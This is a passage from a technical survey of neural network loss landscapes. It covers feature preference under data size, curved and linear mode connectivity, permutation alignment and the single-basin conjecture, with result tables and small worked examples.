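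They tested the theory by training networks to tell whether a coloured handwritten digit was below or above 5. The digit's shape was the reliable feature and its colour was the shortcut. In a second version, the less reliable feature was a set of watermarks, and this time it was the more complex of the two. They first trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and used the costs to predict the size at which the preferred feature would change. Then they trained new networks on the full data at many sizes. They counted a switch when shuffling one feature began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the other.

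The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across all the settings and were close in absolute terms. Adding noise to the colours made networks stop using them sooner. Networks relied on the digit for longer when there were more watermarks, as the theory predicts.

The theory also implies that more data can make a network less reliable. In the watermark version, reliance on the digit's shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, then fell as memorising the watermarks became worthwhile. A network could therefore need enough data to stop relying on colour, but not so much that it starts relying on the watermarks.

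The same calculation suggests when networks might switch features in Shah and colleagues' noisy experiment. The noisy coordinate leaves 10% of the examples completely uncertain, so a perfect feature would save 0.1 bits per example. If a banded coordinate took 5,000 more bits to learn, the switch would come at 50,000 examples. On this view, their networks hadn't seen enough data for the better feature to be worth the extra bits. This is an extrapolation, though. Marty and colleagues found that real networks move gradually from one feature to the other, using a mixture in between, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. The theory also assumes that the features are separate, which is rarely true of natural data.

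A deeper limitation is that the experiment uses the network's own learning curves to measure how difficult each feature is. It shows that the speed at which a network learns features one at a time predicts which one it will use when they appear together. That prediction could have failed, but it doesn't explain why a convolutional network learns shapes quickly and watermarks slowly.

### What survives of the argument

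The argument supports a conditional conclusion, that a network is likely to generalise if the right function is easy enough to learn from the amount of data available and no feature that is easier to learn fits almost as well. Ease of learning has to be judged for the particular architecture and training method, since parity's 16-bit description didn't help the transformer find it. The conclusion applies only to new data from the same source as the training data.

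The preference for simple functions still explains why the same network can generalise on true labels and memorise random ones, and it gives a reason why more data often helps. But this explanation depends on the networks people use being able to fit photographs, speech and text with simple functions. Oh and colleagues suggest that some of this match between networks and data may come from selection, because researchers have kept the methods that work on ordinary photographs, and these may work less well on other kinds of data.

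Wilson doesn't claim that soft preferences explain everything about deep learning. He still considers three things relatively distinctive of it: networks learn their own features, one kind of model works on very different problems, and separately trained solutions are connected by paths of low loss.

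## Curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks

Two networks with the same architecture, trained from different random initial weights, usually end up far apart in weight space. Mode connectivity is the finding that a continuous path of low loss often connects these two solutions, or modes.

A path between the weight settings $w_1$ and $w_2$ is a continuous function $\phi(t)$ with $\phi(0)=w_1$ and $\phi(1)=w_2$. The loss barrier on it is

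$$\max_{0\le t\le 1}\;\big[L(\phi(t)) - (1-t)L(w_1) - tL(w_2)\big]$$

A path exists between any two weight settings, so the finding is only about how low the loss barrier along such a path can be. In experiments the barrier is rarely exactly zero, and whether it counts as low depends on what it is compared with.

### Isolated valleys

Researchers used to picture good solutions as isolated points. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) gives two reasons for this view: the number of local minima can grow exponentially with the number of weights, and the loss is high on the straight line between two trained networks. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) describes a version in which each minimum lies at the bottom of its own valley, whose width reflects how well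 the network generalises.

In *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* (2016), Freeman and Bruna found low-loss paths between small networks, and these paths became more winding as the loss fell. But according to Garipov and colleagues, Freeman and Bruna's method had trouble keeping even 80% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. In 2018, two groups independently found much better paths between larger networks.

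### Training the bend in a curve

Garipov and colleagues treat the path itself as something to train:

1. Train two networks from different random starts, and keep their weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ fixed from then on.
2. Choose a curve between them with one adjustable bend $\theta$, which is itself a full set of weights. One choice is the Bezier curve $\phi(t) = (1-t)^2w_1 + 2t(1-t)\theta + t^2w_2$. Another is two straight segments that meet at $\theta$.
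3. Draw a random $t$ between 0 and 1, and compute the loss gradient of the network with weights $\phi(t)$ on a batch of training data.
4. Use this gradient to move $\theta$. For the Bezier curve, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by $2t(1-t)$, so points near the middle of the curve move the bend most.

Repeating the last two steps lowers the average loss along the curve. The search adjusts only as many parameters as a single network has, and a pass through the data usually takes less than 50% longer than in ordinary training.

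The table gives results for Bezier curves on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes). The "Ends" column is for the worse of the two trained networks, and the other columns are for the worst point on each path. The loss includes the weight-decay penalty.

| Network | Data | Training loss: ends | Curve | Straight line | Test error (%): ends | Curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
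| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.657 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 3.18 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 7.01 | 7.01 | 90.0 |
| ResNet-158 | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 2.613 | 5.74 | 6.24 | 80.0 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 0.038 | 2.203 | 4.56 | 4.83 | 66.6 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 29.94 | 31.23 | 99.0 |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 0.098 | 5.530 | 24.41 | 26.10 | 98.8 |

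On the straight line between the two VGG-16 networks for CIFAR-10, the loss rose above 2.3, which is the loss of a network that gives all ten classes the same probability. On the curve, the loss never exceeded its value at the ends. The result was similar for a recurrent network that predicts the next word. Its test perplexity (lower is better) was about 79 at the ends and at most 84 on the curve, but reached 616 on the straight line.

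The curves aren't much longer than the straight line between the networks, at 1.3 to 2.1 times its length on CIFAR-10. They also aren't unique. Two bent lines trained between the same pair of VGG-16 networks ended up with bends 29.6 apart, although both bends started training at the same point and the networks were only 50 apart.

Constant accuracy along a path means little by itself, so experiments also have to track the loss. In a ReLU network without batch normalisation (a common step that rescales each neuron's activity using averages over a batch), one can shrink all the weights towards zero, with a suitable adjustment to the constant terms, and then grow them into the other network's weights. Shrinking scales all the outputs by the same factor, so the predicted labels stay the same until the weights reach zero, but the training loss rises substantially along the path.

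The curves that Garipov and colleagues trained also pass through networks that make different predictions. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, averaging the outputs of the two end networks gave a test error of 22.0%. Averaging the outputs of 50 networks along a bent line between them lowered the error to 21.03%, about the same as averaging three independently trained networks (21.01%). If every network along the path had computed the same function, averaging their outputs wouldn't have helped.

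### Relaxing a chain of networks

Draxler and colleagues borrow a method that chemists use to find the easiest route from one arrangement of atoms to another. They place a chain of networks at equal distances on the straight line between two trained ones, and lower the loss of each network in the chain by gradient descent. But they remove the part of each gradient that points along the chain, since otherwise the networks would slide towards the two ends and leave the part of the path with the highest loss unexamined. After each step they space the networks evenly again. Occasionally they measure the loss between neighbours and add a network where it is much higher than expected.

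Sun and colleagues point out that Garipov and colleagues minimise the average loss on the path, while Draxler and colleagues minimise the highest loss. Draxler and colleagues also used the fact that paths can be combined. If one path joins network A to network B and another joins B to C, together they join A to C, and the highest loss on the combined path is the higher of the two maxima. They could therefore replace a high-loss path with a detour through other networks.

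They trained ten networks of each architecture. These are some of the results, averaged over the networks and the paths between them (a DenseNet is a convolutional network in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly):

| Network | Data | Training loss: ends | Highest on path | Test error (%): ends | Highest on path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, 12 channels | CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4 | 23.6 |
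| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| DenseNet-40-12 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3 | 32.4 |
| DenseNet-100-12-BC | CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 23.7 | 24.6 |

"Essentially no barriers" is a fair description of the DenseNets but a generous one for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, where the highest loss on the path is seven times the loss at the ends. The loss fell below that level about halfway through ordinary training. Each peak loss is only an upper limit, because a better search might find a lower path. These experiments can therefore show that a low-loss path exists, but they can't rule one out.

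*Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021) later reported that many independently trained networks lie in the same multi-dimensional regions of low loss, rather than being connected only by single curves.

### Joining two branches with a second hidden unit

The two-weight network is a small example of how a path can appear. It computes $f(x)=abx$, where $a$ and $b$ are its weights. If the target is $x$, its minima are the two separate branches of $ab=1$.

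With a second hidden unit the network computes $(a_1b_1+a_2b_2)x$, and the minima satisfy

$$a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = 1$$

Now set $(a_1,a_2)=(b_1,b_2)=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$. The loss is zero for every $\theta$, because $\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta=1$. At $\theta=0$ the first unit has weights $(1,1)$ and the second has weights $(0,0)$. At $\theta=\pi/2$ these weights are swapped. At $\theta=\pi$ the second unit's weights are zero again, but the first unit's are $(-1,-1)$, which lie on the other of the two former branches. The second unit's contribution keeps the loss at zero while the first unit's weights pass through zero and change sign.

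The whole set of minima is connected. Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors of incoming and outgoing weights, and write $p=(a+b)/2$ and $q=(a-b)/2$. Then $a\cdot b=|p|^2-|q|^2$, so the minima satisfy $|p|^2=1+|q|^2$. From any minimum, we can shrink $q$ to zero while scaling $p$ to keep the equation true. This path ends on the circle $|p|=1$, where $a=b$, and the circle is connected. With only one hidden unit, $p$ is a single number and the circle is replaced by the two points $1$ and $-1$, so the set of minima is disconnected.

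### Spare dimensions aren't enough

Draxler and colleagues suggest informally that low-loss paths connect large networks because the networks have so many weights. If one weight changes slightly, the others can adjust to compensate, and many such changes could move the network far from its starting point. But having spare weights doesn't guarantee that a low-loss path connects two separately trained networks.

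In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) study linear networks with $l$ weight matrices, all of size $h\times h$, and data that determine the product of the matrices at zero loss. The zero-loss set has $(l-1)h^2$ dimensions, but they prove that it consists of $2^{l-1}$ disconnected pieces for any $h$. With three matrices and $h=100$, the set has 20,000 dimensions and four pieces.

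Their proof uses a continuous symmetry. Multiplying the weights going into a hidden layer by any invertible matrix, and the weights coming out of it by the inverse, leaves the function unchanged. An invertible matrix has either a positive or a negative determinant, and a continuous path from one kind to the other must pass through a matrix with determinant zero, which has no inverse. Each of the $l-1$ hidden layers therefore doubles the number of pieces. Skip connections (also called residual connections) can merge some of them. In a network with three layers of width 1, adding a skip connection reduces the number of pieces from four to three.

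Separate pieces of the zero-loss set may still be connected by paths of very low loss. A path from one piece to another has to pass through a parameter setting at which the network ignores some direction of its input. If the target barely depends on that direction, ignoring it raises the loss very little.

What helps is having more hidden units than the task needs. Freeman and Bruna consider the set of all weight settings with a loss at or below some level, known as a sublevel set. They prove that every sublevel set of a linear network without weight decay is connected if each hidden layer is wider than either the input or the output. The square networks just fail this condition, because all their layers have the same width. (With weight decay, the proof covers only networks with two layers.)

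For ReLU networks, connectivity also depends on the data. Freeman and Bruna describe a network with two hidden units that has to treat two clusters of inputs differently. Swapping the units gives an equally good solution, but any path between the two solutions passes through a point where both units respond to the same direction and the error is large. Draxler and colleagues describe a similar case, in which adding a third neuron removes the obstacle. The third neuron replaces the first while the first changes to match the second, and the second then changes to replace the third. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Freeman and Bruna prove that a path exists on which the loss stays below a bound. The bound gets lower as the layer gets wider, and it also depends on how well a smaller set of neurons could perform the same task.

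### Very wide layers

*On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proves that every sublevel set of the loss is connected if the first hidden layer has at least twice as many neurons as there are training examples. The theorem covers fully connected networks with convex losses and certain piecewise linear activations.

The idea is to bring both networks to a common point. A layer this wide can give the training examples linearly independent features. One can then change the later weights of the first network into those of the second while adjusting an earlier layer to keep the outputs on the training data the same. Finally, one moves each network's outputs in a straight line towards the same better set of outputs, and a convex loss can't rise along the way.

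But the theorem requires the first hidden layer of a fully connected network to have $2N$ neurons for $N$ examples, which is 100,000 for CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues report that Nguyen lowered the requirement to $N+1$ in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2021), but that is still about 50,000. Neither version therefore explains the paths found between networks of ordinary width.

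### Dropout stability

Another explanation relies on dropout stability, which one can check in a trained network. A network is dropout stable if switching off a large share of the neurons in each layer and rescaling the rest barely changes its loss. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) that a low-loss path made of straight segments joins any two ReLU networks with this property.

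In the two-unit example, the path starts at incoming weights $a=(1,0)$ and outgoing weights $b=(1,0)$. The second unit's outgoing weight is zero, so raising $a_2$ from $0$ to $1$ does not change the output. Both units now carry the same signal, so moving $b$ in a straight line from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ does not change the sum. The first unit's outgoing weight is now zero, so $a_1$ can move from $1$ to $-1$ without affecting the output. The last two segments move $b$ from $(0,1)$ to $(-1,0)$ and then return $a_2$ to $0$. The loss is zero along all five straight segments, and the path ends on the other branch.

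In a larger network, half the neurons of each solution act as the working unit, and the other half are free to take on the other solution's weights. The halves won't carry exactly the same signal. But with one hidden layer and a convex loss, moving the outgoing weights in a straight line never raises the loss above the higher of the losses at the two ends. The argument for deeper networks is longer. Lin, Li and Wu (2024), in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, note that the paths of Kuditipudi and colleagues need at most ten segments.

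This explanation relies on another property of trained networks and leaves open why SGD finds solutions that don't need all their neurons. Shevchenko and Mondelli argue in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) that SGD solutions become more dropout stable as networks get wider.

### Star-shaped sets of minima

The paths found in experiments are simpler than those in most of these proofs. Garipov and colleagues needed only one bend to connect their networks. Lin and colleagues explain why such simple paths exist for a two-layer ReLU "student" network with $m$ neurons that imitates a "teacher" whose $M$ neurons point in perpendicular directions. In every zero-loss solution, each student neuron is either zero or a scaled copy of one teacher neuron. A straight line of zero loss joins two solutions unless some student neuron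 copies one teacher neuron in the first solution and a different one in the second.

Suppose that for every teacher neuron there is a student neuron that copies it in both solutions. Then a third solution that uses only these student neurons has a straight zero-loss line to each of the first two, and can serve as the bend. If one draws the two solutions at random, this works with probability at least

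$$1 - M\left(1-\frac{1}{M^2}\right)^{m-2M}$$

For a teacher with four neurons, that is about 73% for a student with 50 neurons and 99% for one with 100.

The same argument gives star-shaped connectivity, in which straight lines of zero loss connect one central solution to each of several others. With four teacher neurons and five solutions to join, the theorem requires over 6,000 student neurons to guarantee this with 99% probability. But if each path may bend once, 20 student neurons are always enough. Lin and colleagues also found star-shaped connectivity in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

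These theorems concern solutions drawn at random, and SGD solutions aren't typical of these. In the student networks, the shortest path between two SGD solutions got closer in length to the straight line as the width increased. The theory predicts this trend for sparse solutions, in which many neurons are inactive, but no such trend for solutions drawn uniformly at random. Lin and colleagues found that SGD tends to reach sparse solutions.

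### Connected solutions can generalise differently

Mode connectivity doesn't explain why networks generalise. If all the low-loss settings form one connected set, that set includes the solutions that generalise badly. In Nguyen's theorem, the connected set contains every perfect fit of the training data, regardless of how well it performs on new data.

A straight path with no barrier can join solutions that generalise arbitrarily differently. The linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with one training example shows this. Its perfect fits form the straight line $w_1+w_2=2$, but on the new input $(1,0)$ the model outputs $w_1$, which takes every real value along that line.

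One could test this on real networks by looking for a path between the two kinds of ResNet18 that Liu and colleagues trained, one from the usual random start and one from the bad start. Test accuracy would have to change by nearly 29 points along such a path, even if the training loss stayed close to zero.

A path can be flat in training loss but not in test error. On the bent line that Garipov and colleagues found between the two Wide ResNets, every point they measured fitted the training labels perfectly, but the test error at the worst point was 10.38%, more than twice the error at the ends. That is a single case, and test error was nearly constant on most of their curves. But the curves joined networks that already generalised well, and they used the same kind of training to place the bend, so whatever makes ordinary training generalise could do the same for the points on the curve.

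Skorokhodov and Burtsev (2019), in *Loss Landscape Sightseeing with Multi-Point Optimization*, give another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the shape of low-loss regions. They chose a black-and-white picture, usually 50 by 50 pixels, and searched for a plane in weight space where the pattern of high and low loss matched the picture. Each pixel stood for one setting of the weights, and they trained the plane's position and orientation so that the loss was low at the black pixels and high at the white ones. With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, they found every pattern of reasonable size that they tried.

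This makes it less surprising that a search through millions of dimensions can find a low-loss curve. However, Skorokhodov and Burtsev could move all the points on their plane, whereas the curve experiments had to join two networks that were already fixed, so their result doesn't fully explain mode connectivity. The landscape's flexibility also depends on the architecture. Random patterns were much harder to produce in networks with batch normalisation.

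On FashionMNIST, the loss patterns looked almost the same for training and test images. The low-loss points therefore generalised about equally well whatever shape they formed on the plane. Separate patches on a plane may still be connected through the rest of weight space, so this experiment can't compare truly isolated solutions with connected ones.

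## Straight paths, neuron permutations and shared mechanisms

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights. Each point on that line is a weighted average of the two sets of weights, so we can compute the loss there directly. Finding a curved low-loss path takes a search, and a search through millions of dimensions may succeed for reasons that have little to do with the two networks.

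### Measuring the barrier

As on curved paths, the loss barrier is the largest rise of the loss above the straight interpolation between the losses at the two ends. *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition. An earlier definition subtracts the average of the two end losses instead. The two definitions agree when the end losses are equal. If the end losses are 0.1 and 0.5 and the loss rises steadily between them, the 2021 definition gives a barrier of 0 and the earlier one gives 0.2. Many experimenters use classification error instead of loss, which gives a barrier in percentage points. The barrier is never negative, so it is zero both for a line on which the loss dips in the middle and for one on which the loss is flat.

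### Copies that share the start of training

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) asked when in training the barrier disappears. They trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies with different random data orders and different random distortions of the images. Then they measured the error at 30 points on the line between the two trained networks, and counted a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

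With $k=0$, the copies share only their random starting weights. For every network except the smallest, the error on the line then rose to the level of random guessing. With larger $k$ the barrier shrank, and it was gone early in training:

| Network | Data | Barrier gone after | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0 steps | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
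| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 passes through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 passes through the data | 20% |

(These figures are for test error. On the training set, ResNet-50 needed longer and Inception-v3 still had a barrier at the latest copying point they tried.)

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could produce the same pattern. To rule this out, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run whatever the value of $k$, and the barriers were indistinguishable from before. So the first few per cent of training determines which region these two networks end up in, and the order of the data afterwards only moves them around inside that region. The ImageNet networks took longer, up to a fifth of training.

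They also connected this to pruning. Small subnetworks of a trained network can sometimes match its accuracy when retrained alone from the weights they had early in training. The smallest ones matched it only when they passed the same two-copies test. A ResNet-20 cut to 16.8% of its weights and reset to its random initial values failed the test and ended up 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the full network.

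### Swapping two neurons

Networks trained from separate random starts fail the straight-line test badly. Entezari and colleagues found that for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the training error rose by about 90 percentage points on the line between two such networks, which is as bad as guessing. This may be because the networks learned different things, or because they learned the same things but stored them in different neurons.

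A network with two hidden neurons shows how the second could happen. It computes

$$f(x) = a_1\,\text{ReLU}(w_1x)+a_2\,\text{ReLU}(w_2x)$$

With $w=(1,-1)$ and $a=(1,-1)$, this is $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $x$ for every input. Swapping the two neurons gives $w=(-1,1)$ and $a=(-1,1)$. This only reorders the two terms of the sum, so the function is still $x$. But halfway between the two settings all four weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input.

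A fraction $t$ of the way along the line, each weight is $1-2t$ times its starting value, so the output is $(1-2t)^2x$. If the target is $x$ and the inputs have an average square of 1, the mean squared error is $16t^2(1-t)^2$. It rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint, then falls back to 0. The barrier is therefore as high as the loss of a network that always outputs zero, even though the networks at the two ends compute the same function.

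Permutation alignment removes this barrier by reordering the second network's neurons to match the first network's, moving each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with it. Here, this makes the two networks' weights identical. Separately trained networks never match this well, but if they have similar neurons, alignment puts those neurons in matching positions.

A layer of $h$ neurons can be ordered in $h!$ ways. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about $10^{3498}$ orderings for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons and about $10^{55109}$ for ResNet50.

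### The single-basin conjecture

Entezari and colleagues proposed what they call a bold conjecture, that these orderings account for the barriers. They propose that, above some network width, most SGD solutions belong to a set in which each network's neurons can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two solutions. After this reordering, ordinary training runs would all lead to a single basin, a region where the loss stays low along straight lines between solutions. The original solutions would then differ mostly in the order of their neurons.

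They proved a version of it for networks with one hidden layer of $h$ neurons at random initialisation, before any training. For an input with $d$ coordinates, some permutation of the neurons keeps the averaged network's output within about $h^{-1/(2d+4)}$ of the average of the two networks' outputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound shrinks very slowly as width increases. With ten coordinates, halving it takes $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) times as many neurons. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the bound is practically useless.

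Their experiments are indirect, because nobody can try all the permutations. They compared separately trained networks with randomly shuffled copies of one trained network, which satisfy the conjecture by construction. Across more than 3,000 networks, the barriers in the two groups were similar and changed similarly with width and depth. For shallow networks on easier data sets, a random search for permutations also lowered the barriers in both groups by similar amounts.

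I would not put much weight on the deeper networks in this comparison. On VGG and ResNet, the search couldn't lower the barrier even between shuffled copies of a single network, where a perfect permutation certainly exists. So the two groups look alike on these networks because the search fails on both.

### Matching neurons

Ainsworth and colleagues replaced the random search with three faster or better-informed methods:

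- **Activation matching** runs the same training images through both networks and pairs the neurons in each layer that respond most alike. Pairing two lists at the lowest total cost is a standard problem with fast exact algorithms.
- **Weight matching** looks only at the weights and makes the two weight vectors as similar as possible. Reordering one layer changes the inputs of the next, so the layers depend on each other, and finding the best overall answer is computationally intractable. The method therefore improves one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until nothing changes. It needs no data and takes from seconds to a few minutes.
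- **A trained permutation** starts from the weight-matching answer and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the loss at the midpoint. It gave the lowest barriers but costs far more.

On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 still had a barrier at their normal widths. It fell as the networks got wider and reached zero for the widest ResNets. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, cite 32 times the normal width for ResNet-20. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67%.

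A failed search can't refute the conjecture, since some untried permutation might work. Ainsworth and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that in narrow networks either their methods miss the right permutation or some other symmetry matters. They also constructed solutions that no permutation can connect. SGD doesn't reach these solutions, so they are compatible with the conjecture. But they show that the single basin, if there is one, depends on how people train networks, not just on the architecture.

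*Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* finds that in two-layer ReLU networks that learn from a teacher network, the barrier after alignment falls, rises and falls again as width increases, a pattern called double descent.

### Averaged neurons lose their signal

Part of the barrier that remains after alignment comes from the loss of variance when matched neurons are averaged, which *REPAIR* (2022) calls variance collapse. If the outputs of two matched neurons each have variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$, their average has variance $(1+\rho)/2$. With $\rho=0.5$, a quarter of the variance is lost, and if every layer lost the same share, only about 6% would be left after ten layers.

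The remedy is to rescale each neuron of the averaged network. *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)* (2023) describes this as setting the mean and spread of the neuron's input signal to values interpolated between those in the two original networks. This takes a few passes of training data through the networks. It reduced the barrier after alignment from 16% to 1.5% for a standard ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

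The corrected network is no longer on the straight line, as *REPAIR* acknowledges, so this result supports a weaker claim than the conjecture. The matched neurons are compatible enough to average, but at practical widths the averaged network has to be corrected. Layer normalisation, which rescales activity inside the network, lowers the barrier even before any correction. That helps to explain why Ainsworth and colleagues, whose networks used it, got better results than earlier groups.

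### Transformers need more than permutations

Transformers have symmetries that reordering neurons doesn't cover. In an attention layer, the network compares two tokens by turning one into a vector $q$ and the other into a vector $k$ and taking their product $q\cdot k$. Rotating both vectors by the same amount leaves the product unchanged, so two transformers can compute the same function with every coordinate of $q$ and $k$ blended differently. A permutation can reorder the coordinates but can't unblend them. (A ReLU between the layers would rule out most such rotations, because it acts on each coordinate separately.)

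*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that Theus and colleagues were the first to demonstrate linear mode connectivity for transformers, in 2025, using a wider class of symmetries that includes permutations. This favours the idea behind the conjecture, that barriers come from equivalent ways of writing the same function, over its original wording, which covers only permutations.

### One ordering for each pair, or one for each network

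The conjecture requires each network to have a single permutation of its neurons that works with all the other networks. Most experiments test a weaker claim, because they look for a new permutation for each pair. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes this pairwise claim from the stronger one.

The paper's evidence for the strong claim is that aligning two networks with a third, unrelated one lowers the barrier between the first two, even though they were never matched with each other. The effect grows with width. The paper also finds that a permutation that aligns two trained networks aligns them at corresponding points throughout their training. Together with the results of Frankle and colleagues, this suggests that each neuron's role is settled early in training.

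When networks are matched in pairs, matching A to B and then B to C can give a different neuron ordering from matching A to C directly. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, avoids this with an algorithm that aligns all the networks to a shared arrangement, so that matching around any loop returns every neuron to its original place. Entezari and colleagues had earlier tried to align five networks at once with a random search, which barely lowered the barriers, though it did better with two.

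### Very wide networks connect without alignment

Ito and colleagues found that sufficiently wide networks have linear mode connectivity without any permutation if one calibrates the softmax temperature. Calibrating means multiplying the output scores at each point on the line by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This changes the network's confidence but not its predicted label.

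A four-neuron version of the two-neuron example shows how this can work. One solution computes $\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)$ with the first two neurons, and the other uses the last two. At the midpoint all the weights are half their original size, so each pair contributes $x/4$. The output is $x/2$, which has the right shape and only needs doubling.

In larger networks the two solutions don't use separate neurons, but they can still avoid interfering. Let $W_A$ and $W_B$ be the weights of a layer in the two networks, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ the signals that enter it. If the averaged network passes on the average signal, the next layer computes

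$$\tfrac12(W_A+W_B)\cdot\tfrac12(h_A+h_B)=\tfrac14\big(W_Ah_A+W_Bh_B+W_Ah_B+W_Bh_A\big)$$

The last two terms are interference, because each applies one network's weights to the other's signal. If these terms vanish and ReLU acts roughly additively on the two signals, the averaged network carries out both computations side by side. After $\ell$ layers, its signal is the sum of the two original signals divided by $2^\ell$. With five layers, its scores are 1/16 of the average of the two networks' scores, and calibration restores their size. The averaged network is then an ensemble, predicting from the two networks' combined scores.

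This supports the conjecture but makes it less interesting. Leaving every neuron in place counts as a permutation, so the conjecture holds almost trivially for very wide networks, at least for the calibrated loss. But low loss along the straight path no longer shows that the two networks learned the same features. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) and related work instead attribute connectivity after ordinary matching to the similarity of the networks' hidden layers.

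The networks involved are wide, with 8,192 neurons per hidden layer for fully connected networks and 16 times the normal width for VGG-11. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) reduce the width needed by choosing permutations that minimise the interference terms, whereas earlier methods maximised similarity. By adding the weights, they could even merge a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothes. Those networks had learned different tasks, so a successful merge doesn't show that two networks compute in the same way.

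### Networks whose neurons have fixed roles

Another way to test the conjecture is to remove the symmetry before training. If permutations cause the barriers, separately trained networks whose neurons can't be swapped should connect without alignment. Researchers have built such networks, for example by fixing some of each neuron's weights at random values that stay the same in every run. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, report that only some of these networks connect without alignment.

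They explain the difference by how large the trainable weights must be for neurons to swap roles. Suppose each of two neurons has a fixed weight plus a trainable one, and the layer needs total weights of 4 and −4. If the fixed weights are 3 and −3, giving the first neuron the total of 4 requires trainable weights of size 1, while swapping the totals requires size 7. Training that favours small weights will produce the first assignment every time. If the fixed weights are 0.1 and −0.1, the sizes are 3.9 and 4.1, and the random initialisation determines which assignment training produces.

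Two formally different neurons may also be nearly interchangeable on real inputs, because of correlations in the data. If a neuron isn't connected to a certain pixel, neighbouring pixels may supply the missing information, so the neuron can still do the job of one that is connected to it.

This is better evidence for the conjecture than another permutation search would be, because it changes the supposed cause and looks at the effect. But it covers only modified architectures. It also shows that approximate symmetries that hold only on the data, and not just exact permutations, can prevent a straight low-loss path between networks.

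### The line isn't a simple bowl

Kiss and colleagues looked for the best point on the line between two networks instead of the worst. They trained 100 ResNet-20 networks at each of several widths on CIFAR-10 and aligned them in pairs. At 16 times the normal width, moving a tenth of the way from one network towards its aligned partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell again closer to the midpoint.

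The gain is tiny but depends on the direction. Moving towards an unaligned partner lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving the same distance in a random direction changed nothing. When the experimenters deleted 95% of the weights, which cut average accuracy from about 94.5% to 74.6%, the gain rose to about 1.5 points. So aligned networks do contain something that can improve each other, as the conjecture would suggest. However, two peaks in accuracy with a dip between them don't fit a smooth bowl with its best point in the middle, though the loss may have a different shape. The barrier measures only the worst point, so it can be near zero even when this sort of structure is present.

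### Different optimisers reach different solutions

The conjecture is about SGD solutions, but many networks today are trained with other optimisers. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW with Muon. With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, AdamW tends towards solutions in which no single weight exceeds $1/\lambda$. Muon instead limits the factor by which each weight matrix can stretch any input, also to $1/\lambda$.

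For two-layer ReLU networks, they prove that, for each limit, the perfect fits satisfying it form a connected set if the network is wide enough. For Muon, a width of four times the number of activation patterns is enough, where a pattern specifies which training examples a neuron is on for. With $n$ examples in a plane there are at most $2n$ patterns, so $8n$ neurons are enough, but the number of patterns grows quickly with the dimension of the data. The sets for the two optimisers may or may not overlap. In one small network, AdamW and Muon reach perfect fits in separate pieces of the zero-loss set, and every path between them crosses a barrier.

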